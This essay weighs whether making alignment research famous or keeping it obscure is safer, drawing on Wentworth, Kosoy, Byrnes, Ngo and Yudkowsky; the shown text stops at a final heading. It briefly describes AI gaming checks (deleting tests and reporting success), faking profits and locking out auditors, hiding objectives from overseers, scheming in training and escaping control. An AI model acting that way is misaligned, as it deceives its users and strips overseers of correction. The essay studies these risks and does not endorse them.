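# The effects of making AI alignment research well known and respected

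## What is the question, and what does one need to know to follow it?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend for them. It started as a concern about machines nobody had built yet, and for years a handful of people worked on it in papers and online forums. Today the leading AI companies have teams for it. Alignment researchers have argued over whether this growth is a success, because some of their findings also help people build more powerful AI, and those people may be careless.

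Suppose a researcher finds a way for an AI model to learn what a person wants from far fewer examples of that person's judgement. A developer could use the method to train a model that stops misleading its users about things they can't easily check. But "what a person wants" can be nearly anything, so the developer could also use it to train a model that is better at programming or hacking. The method would have little effect, good or bad, if the researcher told only three trusted colleagues, but if the whole field reads about it, careful and careless groups alike can use it.

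Whether the field is famous is a separate matter from whether the researcher publishes. A published paper in an obscure field can go years with only a dozen readers. Fame enlarges the audience for every finding in the field, attracting engineers at companies that want to be first, students choosing a career, investors and government ministers. It also spreads a general message that no single technical result conveys, which is that serious people think AI could become both very powerful and very dangerous. Most of these newcomers will hear that message without ever reading the researcher's paper, and some will act on it.

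### The terms

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "alignment". Some researchers call a system aligned when it competently carries out the task its user sets. Others consider whether the system, in its social setting, worsens bias, misinformation or polarisation. The oldest usage, from the mid-2010s, concerns very capable future systems that might pursue aims contrary to human interests and escape correction. People with this last concern began the debate about making alignment research well known and respected.

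If a user asks a coding assistant to fix a program that fails its tests, and the assistant deletes the tests and reports success, that is an alignment failure, because the assistant pursued something other than what the user intended. If it honestly tries to fix the program but can't, it lacks the capability. *Capabilities* are what an AI system can do, whatever goals it serves. A model that is good at finding security holes has that capability whether it is used to fix them or to exploit them. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning, and sequential decision-making as other examples.

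*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. A program that only plays chess is not AGI, however well it plays, but a system that could take over the work of an accountant, a chemist and a novelist might qualify. Companies define AGI differently. Jha and colleagues quote OpenAI's charter, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a Google DeepMind scale on which a "competent AGI" equals the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system could meet DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's. Progress has also been uneven across skills, which makes any single threshold less clear. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a framework covering ten cognitive domains on which GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5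 (2025) scored 57%, with strong results in mathematics and poor ones in long-term memory.

An *unaligned AGI* is an AGI whose goals or behaviour are not the intended ones, and which people may be unable to correct. For example, an AGI that runs a company's finances and is told to raise profits might report profits that don't exist, then lock out the auditors who would notice. Locking out the auditors is the more alarming act, because an ordinary faulty product does not resist repair. Jha and colleagues set out the argument that a system smarter than its overseers would have an incentive to hide its real objective until nobody could interfere.

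Research can improve a model's score on a safety measure with or without also improving its general ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the added ability a *capabilities externality*. Their example is truthfulness, which combines accuracy, calibration (being as confident as the evidence warrants) and honesty. Improving accuracy means giving the model more knowledge, which is a capability gain. They therefore advise researchers who want a clear safety gain to work on calibration and honesty. They do not treat capability as bad in itself, since a more capable model may avoid some mistakes, though it may also do more damage.

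The *counterfactual effect* of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose the researcher publishes the new method in March, and a company's own engineers would have found it in June. Publication then gives the company only a three-month head start. The safety benefit is also limited to those three months if the engineers would have used the method for safety too.

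Any estimate of a paper's effect depends on an assumption about what other people would have done if it had not been published, which nobody can observe. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers have made convenient assumptions of this kind. He writes that the future might go in so many ways that a person with a favourite project can usually find one in which the project helps. He describes researchers who expected that someone else would do the risky thing if they held back, when that person was most likely to be another alignment-minded researcher with the same excuse. His is an angry account by a participant, but the problem he describes is real. Each person can be right that holding back alone would change little, even though the group together causes the entire result.

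### Why one finding can serve both ends

The simplest reason is commercial. Developers pay for usefulness, and an AI that does what its user wants is more useful as well as, in one sense, safer. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that people prefer smarter models, so training on people's preferences can amount to training models to be smarter.

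Researchers in different parts of the field can judge the same work differently, as with methods for reducing hallucinations, the false statements chatbots make. A researcher who wants reliable tools or less misinformation will welcome any such method. Jha and colleagues explain why someone worried about an AI takeover may object. A model with a more accurate picture of the world is more competent in general, and it may also have a more accurate picture of its own situation, including who is checking its work and how. That could help a misaligned model deceive its overseers. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave the size of the effect to be measured by experiments.

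Alignment work can also speed up AI development without making any model smarter. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the path from human-level to superhuman AI, suggests that alignment difficulties may somewhat slow capability development, because people cannot make good use of an unsafe or uncontrollable system for automated research or in products. If that is right, a technique that fixes these difficulties could speed up development even if it counts as pure safety work by any test.

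The overlap also appears in benchmark scores. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on general capability tests and the computing power used to train them. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability, including measures of alignment and truthfulness, while measures of bias and calibration correlated much less. The correlation doesn't show whether safety research causes gains in capability, but it does mean that a company can build a bigger model, see its "safety" score rise, and report progress on safety without doing any safety work.

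Some researchers have written about the dilemma in their own papers. Hendrycks and Mazeika drew up a questionnaire for safety papers that asks, among other things, how the work might speed up general capabilities. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a study of how models can learn from specialist feedback, answers that better modelling of what people want "may lead to further capabilities gains" in leading systems and so hasten the danger. The researchers published it anyway, hoping the method would help with tasks such as alignment research. By contrast, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), which proposes testing very strong models by looking for contradictions in their answers, states: "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper."

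The two kinds of work are still different. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted how well image-recognition models detect anomalies, meaning inputs unlike anything in their training. More accurate models generally detected anomalies better, but researchers could also improve detection without substantially improving accuracy. So the externality varies between lines of research, and researchers can measure at least part of it.

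### Four effects of a famous field

Four things might happen if alignment research becomes well known and respected. Arguments about fame often run them together.

1. **Developers adopt the safety content.** A company that would have trained its next model the old way reads about the new method, uses it to catch misleading answers, and releases a model that misleads people less.
2. **Developers take only what adds capability.** The company uses the method to make its model a better programmer and never gets round to the part about misleading answers.
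3. **More people take the risk seriously.** An engineer or a minister who had filed AI risk under science fiction learns that respected scientists work on it, and thinks again.
4. **People who take the risk seriously change the pace of development.** They may slow it down, through laws or by refusing to do the work. They may also speed it up, if they decide that the safest course is to build AGI themselves before somebody worse does.

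Developers can adopt all or part of alignment research that the public has never heard of, and public concern about AI can grow even if no developer reads the research. That concern affects AI models only through what concerned people do, so more concern doesn't necessarily make AI safer.

Adoption needs the same caution, because its value depends a lot on what the developer adopts. Since "alignment" has several meanings, a company can truthfully say it uses alignment research when it has only taken a way to make its product follow instructions better. From outside, that company looks much like one that has worked hard on keeping a future system correctable, because both sell a better-behaved chatbot.

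The effect also depends on the developer. A careful group that would have delayed a release because it lacked a good test can now run the test and act on the results. A careless group may run the same test once, trust it too much, and release a dangerous system sooner. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika discussed the objection that safety work could create a false sense of safety and speed up deployment. They replied that many companies had no credible safety effort at all, so the danger lay mostly in the future. However, a careless group that was going to build AGI regardless might do less harm with a partial alignment method than with none. Whether the research makes such a group more or less dangerous depends on what the group would have done without it, and on whether a partial method helps enough to matter.

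### From a few forums to the main conferences

The field had about 50 full-time workers in 2015, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), though a reader who had been around at the time replied that he would have guessed 30 at most. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum. Ngo describes how the work moved into companies over the following years, as researchers who had blogged about alignment took jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind built a technical team for AGI safety, and Anthropic presented its early language assistants as alignment research. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), which lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, finds that money and research attention rarely moved together and that one often trailed the other by years. It concludes that the usual summary, in which philosophers worried first and language models then brought in the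 engineers, is too simple.

McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked in technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. AI safety is a broader field than alignment. The counts for individual organisations are educated guesses based on team pages and published work, and several readers thought the figures for the big companies were too low.

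Conference papers give a firmer trend. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by the three main machine learning conferences from 2019 on. Safety papers made up 0.3% of the total in 2019 (9 papers), 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers), with one of the three conferences still to come that year. The percentages are rough because the model saw only titles and abstracts, and much safety work never goes to a conference, but the rise is too large for any plausible error to explain.

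Who writes the papers has changed too. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to one of the dedicated safety organisations or funders that the survey tracked. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available were. Most of the growth comes from researchers outside the original community, as one would expect of a subject that has become respectable. Companies have contributed to this growth. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined generative AI papers from five leading AI companies and six universities, and found that the companies' safety research was increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release.

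The field has since gained official standing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Alibaba and several government safety institutes. The workforce is still small compared with the industry it studies. In March, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Public attention is no longer in proportion to the size of the workforce. In September 2026, a post on X by a researcher named Jacob Coxon, announcing that he had resigned from Anthropic, drew 159 million views. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, wrote that the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin from AI had gone from a fringe obsession to the thing everyone was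 talking about.

The fame is uneven, though. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference survey, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it behaves as it does. Only 27 are about agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. A theorist working on agent foundations can still publish openly and have hardly any readers.

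## Is it safer for alignment research to stay obscure or to become well known?

Theoretical alignment work may be safer when hardly anyone reads it than when its author is famous. In July 2022, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who studies abstraction (how a mind or a machine uses a few concepts to deal with a complicated world), argued that obscurity protects most of this work from misuse. He summarized the situation as "nobody cares" and concluded that theorists could publish most of their work without worrying much.

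Wentworth thought the work itself could do harm, because the hard parts of alignment are largely about understanding intelligence and agency, and anyone who understood those well would also know a good deal about building more capable machines. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* similarly predicts that whoever untangles the messy insides of a trained model well enough to direct it will also make it more capable, because a tangled system wastes effort and makes mistakes. So Wentworth's case depends on few people ever using his findings.

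### Why hardly anyone uses theory

An idea spreads only if each person who takes it up passes it on to more than one other person on average. Wentworth thinks most research falls short of that. Excluding self-citations, he estimates that the median number of citations is about zero, and that the median number of people who make any effort to use a finding is also zero. He thinks most existing citations come from people who noticed that a paper was vaguely related to their own but never read it through. If these rough guesses are right, a theorist who wants privacy can usually get it without trying to hide their work.

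Engineers also have a good reason to ignore theory, which is the work needed to turn a theoretical idea into something that helps a working system. Wentworth calls this the *theory-practice gap*. Suppose a theorist proves that a certain way of summarising information loses nothing a learner will need later. An engineer would need months to turn the result into code, would probably need a further insight that the theorist didn't have, and might need a tool that nobody has built. Most ideas fail along the way, and machine learning has an unusual number that sound good to clever people but still fail, so it is sensible for engineers to wait until somebody shows an idea working. The gap slows the few people who try to apply a theory and stops most others from trying.

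The history of deep learning supports this part of the argument. Researchers spent years on elegant ideas that turned out to be nearly useless, including much of the work on Bayesian neural networks, which are designed to estimate the uncertainty in their predictions. Other ideas worked, but arguably not for the reasons their inventors gave. Developers already have plenty of ideas and mainly need to know which ones are right, which they can rarely learn from a theory paper.

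Wentworth thinks a theorist can lose this protection in two ways. After a striking demonstration, engineers know that somebody has already put the theory into practice. And if the theorist is well known, people will read their theories before anyone has shown that they work.

A reader asked Wentworth about a hypothetical researcher who invents a way for an image-recognition system to report that it doesn't recognise an input, so that it no longer calls a teapot a dog. Should the researcher test the method on a large standard collection of images and then tell nobody? The researcher can't find out whether the method matters without producing the evidence that would make it spread. Wentworth's general advice, which partly answers the question, is that secrecy should usually be temporary, lasting long enough for the researcher to try the idea on something small and see whether it matters for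 capabilities in the short term.

His argument covers only theory. An applied method such as RLHF, which trains a model on human ratings, spreads as soon as its inventors show a chatbot that people prefer.

### Three levels of secrecy

Wentworth recommends no special precautions for most theoretical work. Researchers can write freely in public as long as they publish no striking demonstrations, have little reputation outside the alignment field, and aren't working on anything that would directly and immediately advance capabilities by a lot.

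If the work might do that, he would not publish it, and might not share it with anyone. A small audience wouldn't reassure him, because even one reader could see the gain and rush to build a demonstration. But he wouldn't worry much about a government spying on his documents, because spies don't usually publish what they steal.

He reserves extreme security, the kind meant to keep out a determined intelligence agency, for cases where an adversary is likely to pay attention and the finding offers an immediate and very large gain in capabilities, with almost no gap between theory and practice. He hopes such cases will be rare. He also says he doesn't much trust his own judgement about security, and asks readers to criticise him.

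Conjecture, an AI safety company, has published an internal policy on the same problem, after feedback from Wentworth and several people who disagreed with him. The company notes that few people had tried to turn the discussion into rules an organisation could follow.

Some alignment researchers want far more secrecy than Wentworth does, and think nearly every idea about AI should be discussed only in private among trusted colleagues. Many more people work on capabilities than on alignment, with much more money, so a finding that is useful to both will usually do more for capabilities. Publishing it could therefore make it less likely that alignment is solved first, even though it speeds up both.

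But this policy also damages the research. People think best when others can correct them. A theorist who is too frightened of an idea to test it may believe for years that it is brilliant and dangerous, when a week of experiments would have shown it was neither. Wentworth's default avoids most of that damage, which is a good reason to prefer it for work with no obvious application.

### The promise to stay uninteresting

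A researcher who relies on obscurity has to stay obscure. If she publishes ten quiet papers and then a spectacular demonstration, its readers will look up the earlier papers, and she can't take them back. Wentworth agrees that a theorist who uses the "nobody cares" defence must commit to remaining uninteresting, at least until she is confident that her earlier work won't dangerously speed up capabilities. If her later work is too visibly interesting, she may have to keep it secret.

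He expects the promise to require little sacrifice in most cases, because most early theory will turn out not to matter for capabilities. The sacrifice is large only if the work turns out to be unusually important. But theorists hope to do important work, and they would have to turn down recognition for it just when that recognition might attract colleagues and money.

In the discussion that followed, Wentworth conceded that if his work is useful for alignment at all, it is also most likely to be relevant to capabilities. If a theory of abstraction correctly describes how a learning system forms concepts, an alignment researcher could use it to identify a model's goals, and a developer could use it to build a model that learns faster. A theory that describes nothing real is safe to publish but helps nobody. He is therefore most likely to regret publishing if the work succeeds. This weakens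 his argument because it rests on the median paper, which is a poor guide to the few papers that matter.

Obscurity is also a safeguard with no backup, which is why Wentworth doesn't want to rely on it for anything that directly advances capabilities.

### Why obscurity may defeat itself

Vanessa Kosoy replied that a theorist nobody notices can't help anyone either. Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI* introduces her as an independent researcher supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its work on alignment theory. Her research will matter only if somebody who builds AGI uses it. Even if she joined that project herself, she points out, the work would have to be well enough known to attract the money and people the project needed.

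She also doesn't expect to solve alignment by herself. Other people will have to build on her work, and most of those who could are elsewhere in computer science and have to be drawn in. Many of them want fame and status, as she admits she does, and a deliberately obscure field can't offer those.

Wentworth answered that useful work can reach the right people without becoming famous. Someone who thinks hard about alignment will arrive at certain questions, such as whether an AI's concepts match a person's, and will then look for work on them. An engineer who only wants a more powerful model is much less likely to ask those questions. He agreed that some steps need a large community, such as the slow job of matching many concepts to the places where a trained model represents them. For that, the tools for looking inside models must be widely known, but the theory behind them can stay obscure.

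Kosoy, by contrast, thinks her research already has a solid framework with many open problems, and that it needs closer to 10 people than 1,000 to work on them. The problems may multiply as people solve them, as often happens in mathematics. Fame would still make it easier to get the ten best people. The work might later turn to neuroscience, large experiments or hardware engineering, and the field would then need many people it cannot reach now.

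She also described a kind of group that Wentworth's argument had left out, one that would use alignment research if it were famous but would build an unaligned AGI if it were obscure. A well-funded start-up might be such a group. If alignment methods are a standard part of training a model, its engineers will learn them along with everything else. If the methods exist only in a few forum posts, nobody at the start-up will search for them as Wentworth's interested people would, because nobody there knows that there is a problem. Another participant, who had considered complete secrecy and decided against it, thought the most likely route to disaster was that a company or government would build AGI without enough safeguards, either because nobody had a solution or because the builders hadn't heard of it.

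Kosoy questioned her own example. She wasn't sure whether such a group would be operationally inadequate anyway, meaning that it would fail the six conditions Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a safe AGI project must meet. If every such group would cause a disaster with or without the research, there is no benefit in reaching them by making the research well known.

Kosoy's last point was that more people might take AI risk seriously if alignment were a well-known and respectable subject, though she didn't say what those people would then do. That effect wouldn't depend on anyone using the research.

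This exchange reflected a disagreement about who will build AGI. Wentworth believed that a team capable of solving alignment would understand intelligence so well that it could easily build AGI too, so it wouldn't need to persuade a company or a government. It would need money, but he thought hundreds of millions of dollars were probably already available for something worthwhile, and that billions might be available within a few years. If he is right, the alignment community doesn't need to be well known. One critic replied that once the rest of the world found out about such a plan, it would treat the small group behind it as a threat.

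Later developments have supported Kosoy on this point. Large companies build the leading AI systems, so a theorist who wants a method used in one of them has to reach the people who work at those companies.

Researchers who need a company to adopt their work have a reason to keep quiet about what else the company is doing. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls voting down a critical forum post some years ago, and thinks he did so because he feared the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. This incentive makes respectability less valuable than Kosoy's argument suggests, since the public may hear less from the people best placed to warn it.

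### Theory or trial and error

Kosoy discourages people from using her work to advance capabilities, but accepts that some may do so. Part of her reason for taking that risk is that she thinks a good outcome is more likely if developers reach AGI by understanding how intelligence works than by trial and error. She thinks this is true even if the theory makes AGI arrive sooner, and especially if it also helps with alignment.

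UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wants a theory of training for much the same reason, and warns that without one "we are essentially building AGI through trial-and-error". A model might start to develop a tendency to scheme, meaning to secretly pursue its own aims, at a particular stage of training. With a good theory, a developer could predict this and change the training beforehand, instead of having to rely on tests of the finished model to catch the problem.

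But Kosoy's argument works only if theory replaces trial and error. A company with a lot of computing power may instead use a theoretical insight to speed up its trial and error. AGI would then arrive sooner by the route she considers more dangerous. The theory-practice gap makes this worse, because if engineers ignore theory until somebody shows it working, they will take the pieces that improve the next model and leave the rest.

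Logical induction is a good example. It is a mathematical account of how a reasoner should assign probabilities to statements it hasn't yet had time to prove. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Abram Demski (2025) writes that several people he knows have long seen a risk that mainstream AI developers would take capability ideas from it, but he has come to think that applying it to modern models might be worthwhile. He argues that models too often prefer a convincing answer to a correct one, and that people who rely on them for alignment research may accept a convincing solution that doesn't work. He would like to see a more coherent kind of model widely adopted. Logical induction had been public for years by then, and he was still asking whether anyone could apply it, as Wentworth's model would predict.

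One reader of Demski's proposal objected that it might bring useful and dangerous abilities forward by exactly the same amount, in which case researchers could get the same benefit by stopping work for six months and resuming with better models. Demski granted that his case depends on the companies. He wrote that if they are so confident that they would ignore a warning from their own AI, sharing almost any insight relevant to capabilities with them is a bad idea. That condition seems hard for any theorist to avoid, because a better theory makes a developer safer only if the developer is willing to change course because of it.

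### Readers who know what they are looking for

Wentworth's engineer skims popular papers and ignores obscure theory. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, worried instead about a few pioneers who work far ahead of everyone else and can recognise an important insight without a demonstration. He expects the ideas behind AGI to come from them.

Byrnes compared them to the inventor of the first rocket, in a world where the fastest vehicle is a train. Newspapers report every improvement to trains, but the inventor ignores these improvements because the rocket needs better heat-resistant tiles. The inventor reads everything ever written about tiles, however obscure, and would read even a paper that had found only three readers in ten years.

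Wentworth found little that would stop a pioneer from using his work. Very few people do technical research on abstraction, so anyone who searched for it could well find his. A pioneer could also judge a theory after a few days of study. He took some comfort in thinking that a person who finds obscure alignment work will probably come across a lot of other alignment writing on the way, and may be persuaded by it. But that wouldn't rule out a pioneer who didn't care. He agreed in the end that "nobody cares" was a weaker defence against pioneers than against most people, and that he needed to rethink his position.

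Byrnes wasn't comforted by the thought that pioneers would read the warnings as well. He reads authors such as Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker for their insights but ignores what they say about alignment, which he considers stupid. He imagines that other people might read him the same way.

The objection also weakens Wentworth's answer to Kosoy, which was that alignment researchers could still find obscure theory because they know which questions to ask. Pioneers who ask similar questions can find it the same way, and on Wentworth's own account of alignment they often will, since both groups want to know how intelligence works. Obscurity hides the theory only from people who aren't looking for it, and they wouldn't have used it for alignment or capabilities anyway.

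How much this matters depends on how AGI gets built. If the decisive step is a new idea, as Byrnes expects, one well-read pioneer could matter more than thousands of ordinary engineers. If AGI comes mainly from larger models and many small improvements, there may be no such person, and Wentworth's picture of the distracted engineer is more accurate.

### Publishing 95 per cent of an idea

Researchers seldom know at the start where a line of work will lead. One critic, who had no solution to this problem, described what would happen to a researcher who followed Wentworth's advice. She publishes a series of small results because each looks harmless, then sees that combining them with a new insight would make AI much more powerful. She keeps the insight secret, but 95% of what a developer needs is already in print. Anyone who reads the earlier papers from the right angle could supply the rest,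 and might post it without thinking.

Wentworth replied that an almost complete idea is much less useful than it sounds. If a programmer publishes 95% of a software library, nobody uses it, and another programmer who needs the same functions will probably start from scratch. Without a demonstration, few people would find even the complete library. He guessed that publishing 95% of the insights would cut perhaps 10% off the time before a stranger implemented the idea, and that publishing all of them without a demonstration would cut perhaps 20%.

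If a stranger would otherwise have taken five years, those guesses amount to six months and a year. That isn't much for a single idea, but many researchers publishing many such ideas could add up to more. The comparison with unfinished software libraries also assumes that nobody is looking, whereas people would search a famous field's unfinished work for pieces they could use. The critic raised this possibility, asking what would happen if the researchers one day needed a demonstration to attract support and outsiders then went through everything they had already published. Wentworth answered only that money can take the place of attention.

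### When a field becomes famous anyway

A participant in the 2022 discussion objected that a theorist can't guarantee her work will stay obscure, even if she avoids attention herself. Colleagues may build on her paper, and others on theirs, until a later paper includes a demonstration that everybody sees. Her idea may also spread without her name, as a way of thinking that people pick up from one another. The participant predicted that the field would explode in size within a decade, raising the status of Wentworth's early work along with everything else.

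Alignment research grew quickly, but very little of that growth was in agent foundations, so theorists like Wentworth and Kosoy still have some of the obscurity the field used to have. They have it because most other researchers prefer to work on other topics, and one good demonstration of agent foundations work could change that.

Fame also makes it harder to return to secrecy. In 1940, American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing on nuclear fission, which had been a very popular subject. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that the papers had stopped and correctly concluded that something important was going on. He wrote to Stalin to argue for an atomic bomb project, though it isn't clear that Stalin read the letter. Rivals are more likely to look for a reason when a famous laboratory stops publishing on a subject than when a theorist with a dozen readers does.

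Obscurity leaves more options open, because a field can become famous whenever somebody produces a good enough demonstration but can't easily become obscure again. This is a reason to be slow to publicize ideas whose uses nobody understands yet. It is a weaker reason to hide methods that developers could use safely today, since those methods do no good until somebody hears of them.

### The readers with unlimited time

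The "nobody cares" argument applies only to human readers. Companies train language models on enormous collections of text, which may well include what alignment researchers post online, even if few people have read it. Demski describes a colleague who feared that almost anything published now might do harm, because future AIs will read it and may not be aligned.

Models could learn from the text of alignment research. One participant in the 2022 discussion thought this was mostly good, because a model trained on alignment research should be better at doing it, relative to its skill at making AI more powerful. The same texts might teach a model how to deceive people. Another participant pointed out that the benefit applies only to models people use for alignment work, and asked whether the texts might also make dangerous models arrive some months sooner.

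Wentworth thought the question was minor because an AI capable of taking over the world could work out the relevant ideas for itself, and a small amount of text wouldn't change the motives of one that wanted to take over. The best reply was that a less capable model might be clever enough to interfere with its own training but not clever enough to foresee how that could go wrong. It might misunderstand its own values, as people do, and then make the mistake permanent. What it had read could matter a good deal at that stage.

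Text might also change how a model tends to behave. A company first trains a model to predict text, which produces a *base model* that can imitate almost any writer or character. Further training, called *post-training*, turns it into a helpful assistant. In *Jan's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, Jan discusses an essay that accuses alignment researchers of "instilling the very tendency that they worry about into future models". He admires the essay but thinks it underestimates post-training. In his view, treating a model as an imitator of characters explains base models well but explains the effects of post-training much less well.

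If Jan is right, a company can correct much of what a model picks up from gloomy writing about AI. But the company has to know what to correct, and it can easily miss a habit that appears only in unusual situations.

The field's fame probably affects training data more than any researcher's decision to publish. A single forum post is a tiny part of a model's training data, so Wentworth is right that removing it would achieve little. A famous field leads to news reports, novels and thousands of arguments about AIs that deceive their makers, and no researcher can keep those out by staying silent. Developers could leave some of them out, or add more writing about AIs that behave well.

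AI systems that help with research weaken obscurity more directly. Demski argued in 2025 that language models were already speeding up work on the next generation of language models. Wentworth's theory-practice gap consists of months of skilled human labour, and his privacy depends on nobody having time to search. A developer who can have AI systems read the obscure literature and test promising ideas needs less human labour and time. The experiments still cost money and most of the ideas will still fail, but a defence that depends on people being too busy is weaker now than it was in 2022.

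### Which groups does fame affect?

The arguments for fame and for obscurity are mostly about different developers. Kosoy's argument for fame depends on groups that would use alignment research if they heard of it, and would use it well enough to matter. The argument for obscurity depends on groups that would take only the parts that make their systems more powerful, and would not have found them otherwise. Neither argument applies much to a group that has already made up its mind about alignment research.

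Real organisations don't fit neatly into these categories. A company's safety team may search the literature for anything useful while its product team takes only what raises the next model's scores. A company can also change category as alignment research becomes well known, for instance if new employees expect it to do alignment work.

Which group builds AGI first also matters. Suppose that because alignment research becomes well known, one company adopts alignment methods, but a careless rival gains an insight that puts it a year ahead. The first company's system would be safer, but the rival would finish first. The publicity does less harm if the rival was going to finish first anyway.

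| Kind of group | If alignment research is obscure | If alignment research is famous | Does fame affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores alignment work whatever its fame | Builds AGI without it | Builds AGI without it, unless laws, customers or staff force a change | Only through pressure from other people |
| Uses alignment work only if it is famous | Builds AGI without knowing the methods exist | Adopts some of the methods, with a benefit that depends on how competent and careful the group is | Yes, and this is the main case for fame |
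| Seeks alignment work out anyway | Finds what exists, though a small field has produced less of it | Finds more and better work, and can hire more people who understand it | Indirectly, through the size and quality of the field |
| Takes only the capability insights | Misses most of them, unless it has a pioneer who searches obscure work | Finds them sooner and with less effort | Yes, and this is the main case for obscurity |

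## What makes a group building AGI operationally adequate, and does that settle the matter?

Kosoy wondered whether the groups she hoped to reach would be operationally inadequate anyway. That standard comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He used to complain that a researcher who wanted to help humanity had no AGI project worth joining, and an AI researcher asked him what a good project would need. He drafted an answer in November 2017, which MIRI published in May 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). He lists six conditions, all of which a good project must meet: trustworthy command, research closure (the ability to keep findings inside a trusted group), strong operational security, commitment to the common good, an alignment mindset, and sufficient resources.

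Kosoy's main argument for making alignment research well known fails if the groups she hoped to reach can never become operationally adequate and every inadequate group causes a disaster.

### The danger behind the conditions

Yudkowsky expects that only a few groups will have AGI for some time after it is first built, and he guesses this period will last three months to two years. During it, those groups can still choose to keep their systems weak enough to control. He expects that others will then catch up and that one of them will make its system too powerful for anyone to control, which he thinks would kill everyone.

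A leak would shorten the time a company has to test its AGI safely. Suppose a careful company builds an AGI, restricts what it may do and how much computing power it gets, and sets aside a year for testing. In the second month, a spy copies the files. Only the company's own decisions keep the restrictions in place, so whoever has the copy can remove them and run the system at full power. The company can no longer count on the rest of its year, however good its alignment research is.

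Even without a leak, the first group has to use its lead to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. Yudkowsky thinks it should build the least capable system that could do this. His example is an AGI that makes tiny self-copying machines to melt the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He says he wouldn't really do that, and chose the example to show how drastic the step would have to be.

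Each condition rules out one way the plan could fail. The owners might order the system's release, researchers might publish the ideas behind it, or spies might steal the system. The group might succeed and then use its power selfishly. It might misjudge its own AI, or have too short a lead to work carefully.

### Token, improving and adequate

The researcher asked what would count as minimal, adequate and good on each condition. Yudkowsky prefers a sharp line between adequate and inadequate, but he gave grades, the lowest of which is "token".

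| Condition | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody with real power opposes the very idea of aligning an AGI | A contract gives control of the work to a group inside the project that understands alignment, and not to the board | The whole board understands the danger, and would accept technical leaders keeping a means to erase the disks |
| Research closure | Staff can get away with not publishing, at some personal cost | A closed group inside the project keeps dangerous findings to itself, with the leaders' approval | Everyone agrees with the secrecy, and people learn only what their work requires |
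| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | An employee's little brother couldn't steal the work | A major government couldn't steal it unnoticed without an unusual effort, and the AGI runs in a guarded room with no outside connection |
| Common good | Leaders make vague promises that everyone will get a share | Leaders openly want a good future for everyone, and would release a cancer cure if they had one | Leaders have an explicit long-term plan to serve humanity's considered wishes, and put avoiding harm ahead of their own bright ideas |
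| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely know that an AI won't automatically obey them | The safety team's technical work is neither obvious nor wrong | A person who can invent deep new safety measures leads the technical work, with almost unlimited backing |
| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | Can reach an unusual goal a year or more before the field | Has a two-year lead over everyone |

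Yudkowsky worried about a project's leaders as much as about spies. In 2017 he was thinking of Elon Musk, who, by his account, had wanted to give superhuman AI away as open-source software. Yudkowsky thought that if Musk could sway most of OpenAI's board, the company failed even the "token" grade for command. Musk left the board in February 2018. Yudkowsky also described a grade above "adequate", at which no outside authority could undo the project's safety measures, but he admitted he had no idea how to move towards it without making things worse.

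Closure matters because making a system safe takes time. A project that gives up some capability for safety will fall behind a rival that doesn't, unless it began well ahead, and each capability idea it publishes shortens that lead. According to Yudkowsky, a project usually talks itself out of secrecy because somebody always says that another group will publish a similar idea in six months, and treats anyone who disagrees as conceited.

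For the common good, he defines "adequate" by reference to something like *coherent extrapolated volition*, his term for what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Few organisations of any kind have a policy on that. He also asks for humility with practical consequences, and suggests that if Google or Facebook had thought this way, they would have worried much earlier about how social media affects people's thinking.

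Yudkowsky considers the alignment mindset the hardest condition to meet. He compares it to computer security, where a programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines several ways to break into a system and blocks each one. A programmer with what he calls a *security mindset* designs the system so that they can explain, in a short argument, why no break-in would work, including ones nobody has imagined. He wants the person in charge of an AGI's design to think like the second programmer, and everyone else on the project to expect the job to be terribly difficult.

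In 2017, MIRI did not believe that any project met all the conditions. In 2022, MIRI staff member Rob Bensinger wrote in a comment on Yudkowsky's document that no project was anywhere near meeting them all.

### Does inadequacy make fame pointless?

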